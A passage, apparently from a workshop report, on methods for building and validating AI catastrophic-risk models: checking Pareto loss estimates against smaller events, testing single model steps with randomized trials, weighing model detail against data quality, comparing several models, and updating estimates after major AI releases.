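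Ord and colleagues suggest testing a model against the smaller events it also predicts. If billion-dollar events in the invented example happen 0.5 times a year and the Pareto curve with an index of 1.1 extends down to $100 million, about 6.3 events a year should exceed $100 million. A year with at most one would cast doubt on the model, because its probability under the model is only 1.3%. A year with six would support the lower part of the curve but provide almost no evidence about losses above $1 trillion.

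Jackson and colleagues also suggest testing single steps with randomized trials. For example, the experiment in which novices tried to complete laboratory tasks could correct one probability in a model of biological attacks, but not its estimates of the number of attackers or the deaths from an epidemic. Analysts can also check whether the most important inputs stay the same when different experts supply the estimates, though a model that passes this test may still omit the main danger.

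The participants disagreed about how detailed models should be. A more detailed model can represent an attack more faithfully, but it requires estimating more inputs and making more assumptions about how they are linked. Going from five inputs to ten raises the number of pairs that could be linked from 10 to 45. Some participants thought that extra detail gives a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor, and preferred simpler models meant only to get the order of magnitude right.

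There was more agreement about using several models and comparing their results. Weather forecasters do this successfully, but they can give more weight to the models that have predicted past weather best. AI risk models have no such record, so their weights would have to come from judgement. If all the models leave out the same scenario, their agreement does not show that the scenario is unimportant.

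Most participants wanted modellers to update their estimates when the evidence changes, such as after the release of a much more capable AI system, rather than only on fixed dates. That requires a record of the assumptions behind each number and enough people to revise them. If consulting human experts takes eight weeks, as at SaferAI, a new AI system could make their answers outdated soon after they finish.
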